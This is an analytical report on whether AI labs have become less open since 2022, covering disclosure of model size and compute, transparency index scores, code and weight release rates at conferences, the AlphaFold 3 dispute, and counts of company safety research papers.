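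Google became less open at almost the same time. In April 2022 it published PaLM's size (540 billion parameters), its training settings, the number of chips used and the proportions of different kinds of text. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4, it announced PaLM 2 but withheld the model's size and architectural details from the report. Google said only that the largest version was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM.

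Several of the missing items probably reflect one decision, because they reveal each other. For a language model of this type, a standard approximation is:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text*

Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens (words or parts of words), and then by six, gives the approximate number of calculations used to train it. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the result is 3.15 × 10²³, almost exactly the figure OpenAI published. For Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the result is 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches the published figure. A company that wants to hide its model's size therefore has to hide either the compute or the amount of data as well. Google made a similar point to Wan and colleagues, arguing that compute and parameter figures together could help outsiders work out its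 methods. Because these disclosures are linked, a fall of four points on the checklist is not evidence of four separate decisions to disclose less.

Meta and DeepSeek both built leading models in 2024 and described them in detail. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives the number of layers, the learning rate and the division of the training text among general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages. DeepSeek's V3 report covers the architecture and settings in as much detail and gives the total chip time, about 2.8 million hours. Neither company named most of its sources of text. Even the open companies are vague about training data, and only GPT-2's document, of those in the table, gets full marks for it.

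Meta did not keep this up. According to Wan and colleagues, it released no technical report for Llama 4 in 2025, though anyone can download the model.

### How often developers disclose the basics

Eight documents can show that a change happened, but not how common it is. The largest relevant dataset comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of notable AI models. Epoch AI includes a model if it beat the best previous result on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, had a million monthly users or has similar historical importance.

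Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses this list to chart the size of notable models. Reported parameter counts grew quickly until 2022 and have stayed near one trillion since. The institute attributes at least part of this plateau to the leading companies no longer reporting the figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released several of the most expensive recent models without disclosing parameter count, dataset size or training time. Reported dataset sizes and training times also rose into the early 2020s, reaching tens of trillions of tokens and more than 100 days, before the data became patchy. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

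Stanford HAI charts the values themselves, not the share of models that have one. The yearly rate of disclosure would be:

*disclosure rate = notable models whose developer published the figure ÷ all notable models that year*

Anyone who measures disclosure from Epoch AI's list has to separate published figures from outside estimates. When a company does not report its compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware, the architecture and data or, failing those, the model's benchmark results. GPT-4 appears in Stanford HAI's charts of dataset size and training time even though OpenAI published neither. Counting every filled cell in the database as a disclosure would make the companies look much more open than they are. The error would be largest for compute, because it is the easiest figure to estimate.

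The rate could also fall without any company changing its policy. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and universities produced one, far fewer than in the past. Academics nearly always publish a paper with their model, so the rate falls as their share of models shrinks. A decision by OpenAI alone could also move the rate by 20 percentage points, because it produced 19 of the 2025 models. Google produced 12 and Alibaba 11. Separate rates for each company would avoid both problems, although most would be based on fewer than ten models a year.

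### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most thorough scoring of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Princeton and other universities has published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. About a third covered the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and compute, and the rest covered the model itself and its use after release.

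The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Meta and OpenAI went from the top of this group to the bottom. (Wan and colleagues also give 2025 scores of 28 for Meta and 43 for Anthropic, but only 31 and 46 are consistent with their published average.) Outside the group, the French company Mistral fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, the largest drop of any company. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells models to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

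Much of the 17-point fall in the overall average comes from a change in the companies scored. The 2025 edition added DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. It dropped five companies from 2024 that had averaged about 63, a figure inferred from the published averages. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only six points, from about 55 to 49. It would have fallen further without large gains at IBM and Writer, as the other seven lost nearly 15 points on average.

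The indicators changed as well. Of the 100 used in 2025, only nine were unchanged, 36 were modified, merged or split versions of old ones, and 55 were new. The team also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model generated text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points.

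The way the information is gathered can raise or lower the scores. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information, and companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 therefore came from companies answering the index's questions. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% agreed in 2025. Microsoft was among those that declined in 2025, and it has no score for that year.

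Six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit reports, so the team compiled the information itself. These six scored about half as high as the companies that submitted their own reports. Some of them may be more secretive, but the team also could not find information that existed only inside a company. Anthropic and Mistral had submitted reports in 2024, so part of the decline in their scores may come from the change in who compiled the information.

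The best evidence of a real retreat is therefore specific information that a company has stopped disclosing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had put its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens but later gave no figure. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips for an earlier Llama model but gave no number for Llama 4. Mistral's case is different because the index scores one flagship model per company, and Mistral's flagship changed from a model that anyone could download to one that it did not release for download.

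The total score is also a poor measure of methods specification, since a company can earn many points for its usage policy or its privacy rules. Four of the topics in the 2025 edition, with 30 indicators between them, deal directly with how a company built its model:

| Company and model | How it got the data (12) | Size and contents of the data (5) | Compute (9) | The model itself (4) | Total (30) | Overall score (100) |
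|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 41 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 31 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 30 | 95 |

Excluding IBM, the companies with the highest overall openness scores disclose the least about how they built their models. Of the other six, Anthropic has the highest overall score but earns only four of the 30 points for disclosing how its models were built, while Alibaba has the lowest overall score and earns seven. Anthropic and OpenAI score much better on risks, safeguards and policies. Using the overall score to judge whether labs still explain their methods would therefore rank Anthropic above DeepSeek, which discloses more than twice as much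 about how it built its models.

IBM's perfect score of 30 shows that companies can disclose all of this, but IBM has unusual incentives. It sells to businesses that want to know what is in a model before they rely on it, and it was not trying to make Granite the most capable model in the world. Wan and colleagues note that developers reveal the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

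### Famous models and ordinary papers

These flagship models cost far more than an ordinary research project, and their methods are the ones competitors would most like to have. OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of how much its typical paper discloses.

A regulator who wants to know what is in a system that millions of people use can ignore the lab's other papers. But showing that a lab has become less open across all its research requires a random sample of that research.

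Researchers should sample from a list of everything each lab released each year, including conference papers, preprints, technical reports, system cards and substantial blog posts. They should draw a separate sample for each lab and year, so that a prolific lab such as Google does not dominate the results. They should also score every flagship document and report those scores separately, because a random sample could easily miss the document that interests readers most.

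If the share of papers that state their compute fell from 50% to 35%, researchers would need about 170 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Gundersen and Kjensmo sampled 100 papers per conference, which gave a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Combining all 400 papers reduced it to about four. For labs with as few papers as OpenAI and Anthropic, it makes more sense to read them all rather than take a sample.

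Not every item applies to every paper. A mathematical proof has no training data, so marking training data "absent" would penalise a lab for doing theory. Gundersen and Kjensmo handled a similar problem by leaving out the data group when an experiment did not need training data. Where possible, the readers should also not know the lab or the year, since someone who expects secrecy from OpenAI may mark an ambiguous sentence more harshly. Removing names and dates would work for most papers, but readers would still recognise the GPT-4 report.

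Finally, the sample has to include models that were released without a report. Suppose a lab releases four models, publishes reports on two of them that each score five out of six, and publishes nothing about the other two. Its average is 5 per report but 2.5 per model, if a missing report counts as zero. A sample of technical reports would leave out Llama 4, which has none, and Meta's average would be higher than if it had published a low-scoring one.

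## How often do the labs release code, data and model weights?

A company can release a model without a report, as Meta did with Llama 4, so a lab's record on releasing materials needs a measure of its own. For papers, the usual one is a code release rate:

*code release rate = papers whose code passes the chosen rule ÷ papers that report experiments*

Papers that consist only of proofs have no code to release, so they stay out of the denominator. The result depends heavily on the rule. A researcher can count every paper with a link to code, or only papers whose link leads to a repository (an online folder of program files) with code in it. Stricter rules require the code to run, or to reproduce the paper's main result. In an invented sample of 100 papers with experiments, the four rules might give these results:

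| Rule | Papers that pass | Why papers drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The paper links to code | 70 | 30 have no link |
| The repository exists and contains code | 55 | 8 links are dead and 7 lead to an empty page |
| The code runs as supplied | 30 | 25 lack files or need repairs |
| The code reproduces the main result | 18 | 12 run but give different numbers |

The release rate is 70% under the loosest rule and 18% under the strictest, for the same papers.

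The strictest rule isn't necessarily the best measure of openness, because a paper can fail it without any secrecy. Code can stop running because somebody else updated a software library, and a result can fail to reappear because the original researchers were lucky. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* describes 22 reproduction attempts. When researchers had shared some code, poor documentation or missing parts were no clear obstacle. Only a handful of those papers had code at all, so this is weak evidence, but it supports using the second rule to study openness. The second rule is also faster to apply, since a program can check a repository in seconds, while the reproduction team allowed up to 40 hours per paper.

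### Following the links

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, applied the first two rules to 55,377 papers published from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. A language model picked the link most likely to lead to the authors' own code, a script tried to copy the repository, and the model then inspected the contents. The researchers adjusted their instructions to the model until the results matched a human reading of 100 random papers.

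Of 3,708 papers from ICLR 2025, 3,272 (88%) had a link that the model classified as the authors' code. The script could copy 2,518 repositories (68% of all papers), of which 1,964 (53%) contained code for training or testing a model and 837 (23%) included trained weights. Some links failed because the model had chosen the wrong one, such as a link to a tool the authors had used, but most of the failed links led to pages that had stopped opening or had never opened.

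Estimates of how many papers come with code vary widely, even for a single conference. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and the agent fully verified 687. Of these, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% had no code. The rest had no experiments or relied on materials that outsiders could not get. In total, 77% had code, compared with 49% in Hicsonmez and colleagues' figures for the same conference. Salunkhe and colleagues also looked at files that authors had uploaded for the reviewers, which a search for links would miss. But they sampled only papers that were also on arXiv and left out the 313 that the agent couldn't fully verify, so their figure may be too high.

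There is less evidence on the two stricter rules. According to Coakley and colleagues, Collberg and Proebsting could run the code for 48.3% of the computer science papers they tested, and did not try to check the results. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, reports that 39% of the papers it examined supplied code that ran without changes.

For the fourth rule, Salunkhe and colleagues asked four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 of the NeurIPS papers. The best agent succeeded with 14 of the 34 papers that had released everything (41%). More of those releases may work, because the agents often gave up early, using an average of only 29% of the available computing time in their failed attempts.

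### From 13% to 69%

Early estimates disagree sharply. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020), an annual survey by two investors, estimated that 15% of AI papers had published code and that this share had risen little since mid-2016. It used data from Papers with Code, a free website that matched machine-learning papers to code repositories.

A year earlier, NeurIPS had reported a figure five times as high. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 74.4% of papers accepted in 2019 had code by the final version, up from less than 50% in 2018. The conference's 2019 reproducibility programme had three parts: a code submission policy, a checklist for authors, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, the organisers expected code with accepted papers but did not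 require it. ICML had reached 67% earlier in 2019, also without making code compulsory.

Most of the difference between 15% and 74.4% probably comes from which papers were counted. Papers with Code tracked machine-learning papers in general, and most of those never reach a leading conference. The database was also incomplete, according to *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021), with no code links for papers published before 2013.

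The NeurIPS figure, by contrast, is probably too high because it relied on authors' own reports. When they first submitted their papers, about 40% said they had provided code, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. If the authors' later answers were equally reliable, the final figure would be about 53%. Few people tested the code. Reviewers reported receiving code 5,298 times but looked at it only 2,255 times. Volunteers in the challenge signed up to reproduce 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, and the organisers concluded that most of their reports could not be reduced to a single score.

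Later studies also found that sharing increased. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and Tao, 2023) found that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control. Coakley and colleagues counted any experimental paper that mentioned a link, and found that the share rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

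After 2024, the direction of the trend depends on the rule. Adding up Hicsonmez and colleagues' figures for the separate conferences gives these totals:

| Year | Papers | Link to code | Repository opens | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7,649 | 65% | 47% | 38% | 20% |
| 2022 | 7,070 | 69% | 53% | 42% | 20% |
| 2023 | 11,129 | 73% | 57% | 44% | 22% |
| 2024 | 11,621 | 80% | 61% | 45% | 22% |
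| 2025 | 17,908 | 83% | 59% | 39% | 21% |

(ICCV takes place only in odd years.)

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with a link rose by three percentage points, while the share with training code fell by six. The rise may not be real, because recent NeurIPS papers include a checklist with its own links, which the language model may have misclassified as links to code. The share with a link barely changed when NeurIPS papers were excluded.

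The fall in training code may be partly due to when the repositories were checked. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected citation counts in January 2026, and if they checked the repositories at about the same time, researchers who presented papers in late 2025 had had only weeks to upload anything. Consistent with this, training code fell by about 11 points at ICCV and NeurIPS, which met in October and December, but by between one and five points at the three conferences held earlier in the year. Checking the same repositories again in 2027 would show how much of the fall was due to delay.

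### Company papers and university papers

Since 2018, company papers have been better documented than university papers, except when it comes to code. In 2024, university papers were more likely to link to code at all five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied, while company papers did better on other items, such as explaining how the researchers had divided their data.

Smaller studies also found that code was available more often for university papers than for company papers. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found public code for 94.0% of university papers and 75.0% of company papers in a survey of language research. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) found software for 45.4% of papers with only academic authors and 31.3% of papers with a company author. It included programs released without source code, so the shares with source code would be lower.

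*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) comes closest to showing what labs do with their models. In a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, it found 94 that presented a new model, of which 69 (73%) came with code. It estimated that the odds of release for a paper written entirely by company researchers were 21.9% of the odds for one written entirely by academics. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a university paper had an 80% chance of release, its odds would be 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The company paper's odds would be 4 × 0.219 = 0.88, a chance of about 47%.

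The estimate is based on only 94 papers, and its published standard error implies a 95% range from about 5% to 90% of the university odds, so the true gap could be very large or quite small. The studies together are stronger evidence than any one alone, because they cover different fields and the gap is in the same direction in all of them.

Companies may also release code late rather than never. At NeurIPS in 2019, company authors often submitted a paper without code and added it after acceptance. By the final deadline, most reported having provided code. Pineau and colleagues heard the objection that company code can contain intellectual property or depend on private software. Hogarth and Benaich similarly wrote that the largest companies' research code is often tied to the internal systems they use to run experiments on thousands of chips. They named OpenAI and DeepMind among the organisations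 that did not publish all their code.

None of these studies gives a yearly release rate for OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Anthropic. Researchers could calculate one by applying the second rule to every paper that names a given lab. They would need to report company-only papers separately, since a university partner may post the code for a joint paper.

### After Papers with Code

Meta, which had owned Papers with Code since 2019, closed the site in July 2025 and redirected visitors to GitHub. Saved copies of the data remain useful for earlier years but are misleading after that. A paper from late 2025 would have no repository listed even if its authors had released code, so a chart from these data would wrongly show sharing collapse when the site closed.

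Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, launched a page of trending papers as a partial replacement. One of its employees, Niels, has since been building a new version of the old site, using AI agents to read papers and compile tables of results. So far he has covered prominent papers with leading results. Both projects help people find code, but neither can be used to calculate a release rate, because they focus on popular papers and leave out most of those published.

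For measurement, the real replacement is software that reads the papers, though the results depend on which part of each paper it searches. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a finding that 19.5% of papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 had a GitHub link in their arXiv abstract. For the same three conferences and year, Hicsonmez and colleagues' full-text search found actual code for 49%. A researcher who compared an abstract-only count from one year with a full-text count from another could easily find a large change where there was none.

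### Notable models

Papers are a poor guide to what labs do with their most valuable systems. Epoch AI's database of notable models therefore records access to a model's weights and to its training code separately. A developer may let people download the weights for any purpose, or only for some. It may instead offer the model through an API (a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the company's computers, usually for a fee), or release nothing.

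Open release became more common in the early 2020s. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) classed 33.3% of new foundation models as open-source in 2021, 44.4% in 2022 and 65.7% in 2023. It counted 149 new models in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. Many of these were small, but each counts as much as GPT-4 in the percentage. If 20 universities each release one small model and a company doesn't release the most widely used model, about 95% of the new models are open.

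The figures for notable models, which are fewer and more influential, are very different. In the 2025 edition of the index, an API was the most common form of release for the notable models of 2024, used for 20 of 61. About 61% of that year's models came without training code, and Stanford HAI put the figure for 2025 at 84%. The list also grew by more than half, so some of this 23-point rise may come from a change in which models qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept the training code for some of their most expensive systems private.

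### What weights allow

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run and adapt the model, test it without the company's permission, and study its internal workings. They cannot rebuild it, because the weights don't show which texts the company used, how it filtered them or what it changed when a training run went wrong. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that weights alone reveal little about the data and training method that produced them.

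Without the data, outsiders also cannot rule out that a model saw the test questions during training. To learn whether a new training method caused an improvement, a team would need the code and the data to train one model with the method and another without it.

For an ordinary conference paper, the training code may be enough, because another team can train a small model itself. Most universities would get more use from the weights of a flagship model, which is too expensive for them to train. The chip time for DeepSeek's V3, for example, would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour per chip. A full release would still let universities examine the data and repeat parts of the work on a smaller scale. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo language models for this purpose.

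### AlphaFold 3

The most public dispute about withheld code was in biology. Proteins fold into complicated shapes that largely determine what they do, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes far more accurately than earlier programs. When *Nature* published the paper in July 2021, DeepMind released the code for running the system under a licence that allowed commercial use. It also released the weights, at first for non-commercial use only, and lifted that restriction the next year. It did not release the training code, so an academic group wrote its own version, OpenFold, which other researchers could train from scratch.

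*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. Google DeepMind had developed the system with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet. It could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs, which made it more commercially valuable than its predecessor. This time the paper came without code or weights. The authors supplied pseudocode, a semi-formal outline of the program's steps, and a free website for non-commercial use. At first the website allowed ten predictions a day and only a short list of small molecules, so researchers could not use it to test a new drug candidate.

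*Nature*'s policy required authors to make the code behind their main claims available, though editors could grant exceptions. Ten scientists wrote an open letter of protest to the journal, and more than 1,000 people signed it. They argued that other researchers could not test the paper's claims or build on them, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code during the review without receiving it.

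Google DeepMind responded within days of publication by promising to release the model for academic use within six months. *Nature*'s editors defended their decision in an editorial later in May. They noted that companies fund most of the world's research and development but publish little of it in peer-reviewed journals, and they wanted companies to keep submitting their work.

On 11 November 2024, just over six months after the paper was published, Google DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3. Anyone could download it, under a licence that forbade commercial use. Scientists had to apply for the weights, and Google decided whom to approve. The terms also prohibited using the system's predictions to train similar models. Google DeepMind again did not release the training code.

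| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for running the system | With the paper | Six months after the paper |
| Commercial use of the code | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Weights | Open download | By application, for non-commercial use |
| Training code | Not released | Not released |

By November, several teams, including Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery, had built their own versions from the published description. The paper therefore contained enough detail for well-funded specialists to rebuild the system in a few months. Most biologists could not have done so, nor could a reviewer with only a few weeks.

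A yes-or-no measure does not describe this case well. AlphaFold 3 would have failed the second rule in June 2024 and passed it in December, although a pharmaceutical company still could not legally use it. Recording each release's date and licence would capture both the delay and the restriction. The protest may also have influenced the release, which is therefore not good evidence of what Google DeepMind would have done if nobody had complained.

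### Changes of course

Meta and OpenAI moved in opposite directions, though neither did so steadily. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted them online. That July it let anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially, except that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. When Salunkhe and colleagues tested their four agents in 2026, they could run the models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax on their own computers, but they had to use Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 through its API.

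OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November. It offered GPT-3 and its later flagship models only through an API, though it released the weights of some other systems, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. In August 2025 it published two language models for download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2. The licence allowed commercial use, but OpenAI did not release the training data or training code. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model available only through OpenAI and its partners.

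Chinese companies mostly moved towards releasing their model weights. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence with almost no restrictions. Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had earlier argued that closed models were better. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models but not some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max.

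Google has similarly released the weights of its Gemma models but not those of its more capable Gemini models. Microsoft has released the weights of its small Phi models. Anthropic has not released the weights of any version of Claude.

The gap in ability between a lab's best model and the best one it lets people download would be a more informative measure of openness than the number of models it has released. A count would put Google and OpenAI among the open companies, since both have models that anyone can download. DeepSeek's gap was close to zero in January 2025, because its strongest reasoning model, R1, was available to download. Anthropic's gap is as wide as it can be, because it has no downloadable model. A company like Google can widen its gap without withdrawing anything, by improving Gemini faster than its downloadable Gemma models.

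## Did the labs' safety research grow or shrink with the rest?

At the leading AI conferences, safety research grew from less than 1% of papers in 2020 to about 6% in 2025. Companies have published more of it too, at least on some topics, but nobody has produced a reliable count for each lab and year. In the one dataset that compares companies with universities, safety makes up a larger share of company papers.

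Safety papers can become a larger share of a lab's output even if the lab doesn't publish more of them. If a lab publishes 40 safety papers each year but cuts its other papers from 160 to 80, its safety share rises from 20% to 33%. Google DeepMind's total output appears to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, so a rise in its safety share would mean little without the number of safety papers.

### Deciding what counts as a safety paper

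*How we define AI safety tools* explains that the Emerging Technology Observatory had to write its own definition of safety research because the field has no authoritative journal and the main repositories have no single category for it. Other researchers have also had to write their own definitions, and they search for the papers in several ways.

The easiest way to identify safety papers is a keyword search. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "alignment", "bias", "privacy", "control", "evaluation" and "testing". About half of their 9,439 papers contained at least one, which is unsurprising because most papers on language models evaluate something. The list did not include "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) or "deception", so a paper that used only those words would be excluded at this stage.

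They then used a language model to check whether the remaining papers were about safety, which cut the total to 1,178. It isn't clear which model they used, because their paper names OpenAI's o3-mini in some places, and o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini in others. Different models may classify borderline papers differently, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess which one to use.

People can judge a paper's purpose better than a word search can, but they can review far fewer papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorized papers for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* by reviewing titles and abstracts themselves and turning to the full paper when in doubt. They used a language model only to check their categories.

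Researchers can also use citations to identify safety papers. Software clusters papers that cite each other or draw on the same earlier work, and researchers decide which clusters concern safety. The safety clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Clustering can find a safety paper that never uses the word "safety", but it also includes unrelated papers from the same cluster, and a paper on a new problem may have too few citations to be placed in any cluster.

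Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, started from people and institutions instead. They added work from 35 labs and individual researchers to an existing collection of safety papers, for a total of 1,780. They chose this method because safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. The method suits a study of the field's ideas but not a comparison of labs, because a lab's total depends on whether someone put that lab on the list.

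*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics. One model screened titles and abstracts and kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics. A second model removed papers in which that concern was a side note. The first stage kept 3,172 safety papers and the second kept 2,182 of them, a drop of 31%.

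Silva also repeated the work on a sample of papers with a model from a different company. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage. In the second they agreed on 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because most papers passed. One of the researchers then read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed in the second stage and agreed with the original model on 29.

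The definition of safety can matter more than the method. Silva compared the first-stage results with an earlier study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who used a broad definition that included general work on making models robust. Of the 1,882 papers they had classed as safety, Silva's model put only 27% in that class and the rest in reliability (31%), general machine learning (32%) and ethics (10%).

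The studies of labs disagree about similar cases:

| Subject | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Safety | Safety | Safety, if that is at least an equal goal |
| Social bias in language models | Left out | Safety | Usually ethics |
| Privacy | Left out | Safety | Usually ethics |
| Harm from products already in use | Left out | Safety | Usually ethics |

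How a study defines safety also affects which topics it finds. Silva tested whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named them in the abstract. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definition classifies most work on bias as ethics. A second test avoided the problem by looking only at wording. Of 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, only three used safety vocabulary to describe the harm.

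### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author named the company as an affiliation. It also had to be technical work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The researchers checked the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in their titles. They found 80 papers and gave each a single category:

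| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods that might be safer) | 2 |
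| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do) | 0 |

This is about 31 papers a year, or roughly ten per lab. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 of 17, but they apparently made that count before correcting the category's total to 19.

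A coding error can substantially change such a count. IAPS's web page for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives a total of 61 papers, but the code had mistakenly excluded some arXiv papers. Fixing the error raised the total to 80, an increase of 31%.

The corrected list still has gaps. In a forum discussion under a post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the list missed about half of the lab's work on mechanistic interpretability, and gave examples. Delaney replied that most of these papers had no matching keyword in the title and no link from the company's website. He declined to add them because including papers suggested by one lab's staff would make the comparison unfair to the other labs.

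Conmy also objected that the list included Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates" but not DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard. Delaney and colleagues had relied on each company's own labels to decide what was a paper, and Anthropic's website labelled the updates as papers. A lab can therefore raise its count by labelling more of its work as papers.

The labs may have worked on a subject even where the table shows a zero. DeepMind, for example, had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI systems cooperate. Delaney and colleagues mention this work and explain that it fell outside their search for reasons such as an outside first author or a title without the right keywords.

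Delaney and colleagues group the papers by company and topic but not by year, so their figures don't show whether the labs' safety research grew or shrank. Sorting the papers by date would not give a consistent trend for DeepMind, because its figures include former Google Brain staff only after the 2023 merger.

A plain count also gives minor and major papers equal weight. Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* is a narrower selection of work relevant to extreme risks. He hoped to have safety researchers score each paper for quality but gave up, mainly because he expected to struggle to find scorers. He says that his choices were inconsistent and that he mostly ignored work done jointly with outsiders, so the list is better for finding papers than for ranking labs.

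### Company papers and university papers

Strauss and colleagues' dataset covers more companies and a longer period. They count 383 safety and reliability papers from the five companies and 795 from the six universities.

Their main table lists these figures alongside totals for "all generative AI" of 2,157 for the companies and 6,104 for the universities, so safety's shares are 18% and 13%. An appendix table using fractional counts lists safety as 255 of 1,272 for the companies (20%) and 438 of 3,140 for the universities (14%), but a footnote gives the fractional shares as 16% and 12%.

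The likeliest explanation is a mislabelled row. The four numbers in the main table add up to 9,439, the size of the whole dataset, so "all generative AI" must mean the papers that are *not* about safety. The appendix follows the same pattern, since 1,272 plus 255 makes 1,527, the fractional total for the companies elsewhere in the paper. Adding the safety papers back to the totals gives lower shares that nearly match the footnote:

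| Calculation | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers, totals as labelled | 383 of 2,157 (18%) | 795 of 6,104 (13%) |
| Fractional, totals as labelled | 255 of 1,272 (20%) | 438 of 3,140 (14%) |
| Fractional, as stated in the footnote | 16% | 12% |
| Whole papers, with safety papers added back | 383 of 2,540 (15%) | 795 of 6,899 (12%) |
| Fractional, with safety papers added back | 255 of 1,527 (17%) | 438 of 3,578 (12%) |

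The companies have a higher share of safety papers than the universities in every row, by about four to six percentage points. Some of this lead may come from the website material that Strauss and colleagues added only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish a good deal on safety. These two labs account for 126 of the 1,527 company papers. If 60% of those 126 concerned safety, which is only a guess, the combined share at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft would be about 13%, hardly more than at the universities. In that case, OpenAI and Anthropic would account for most of the difference.

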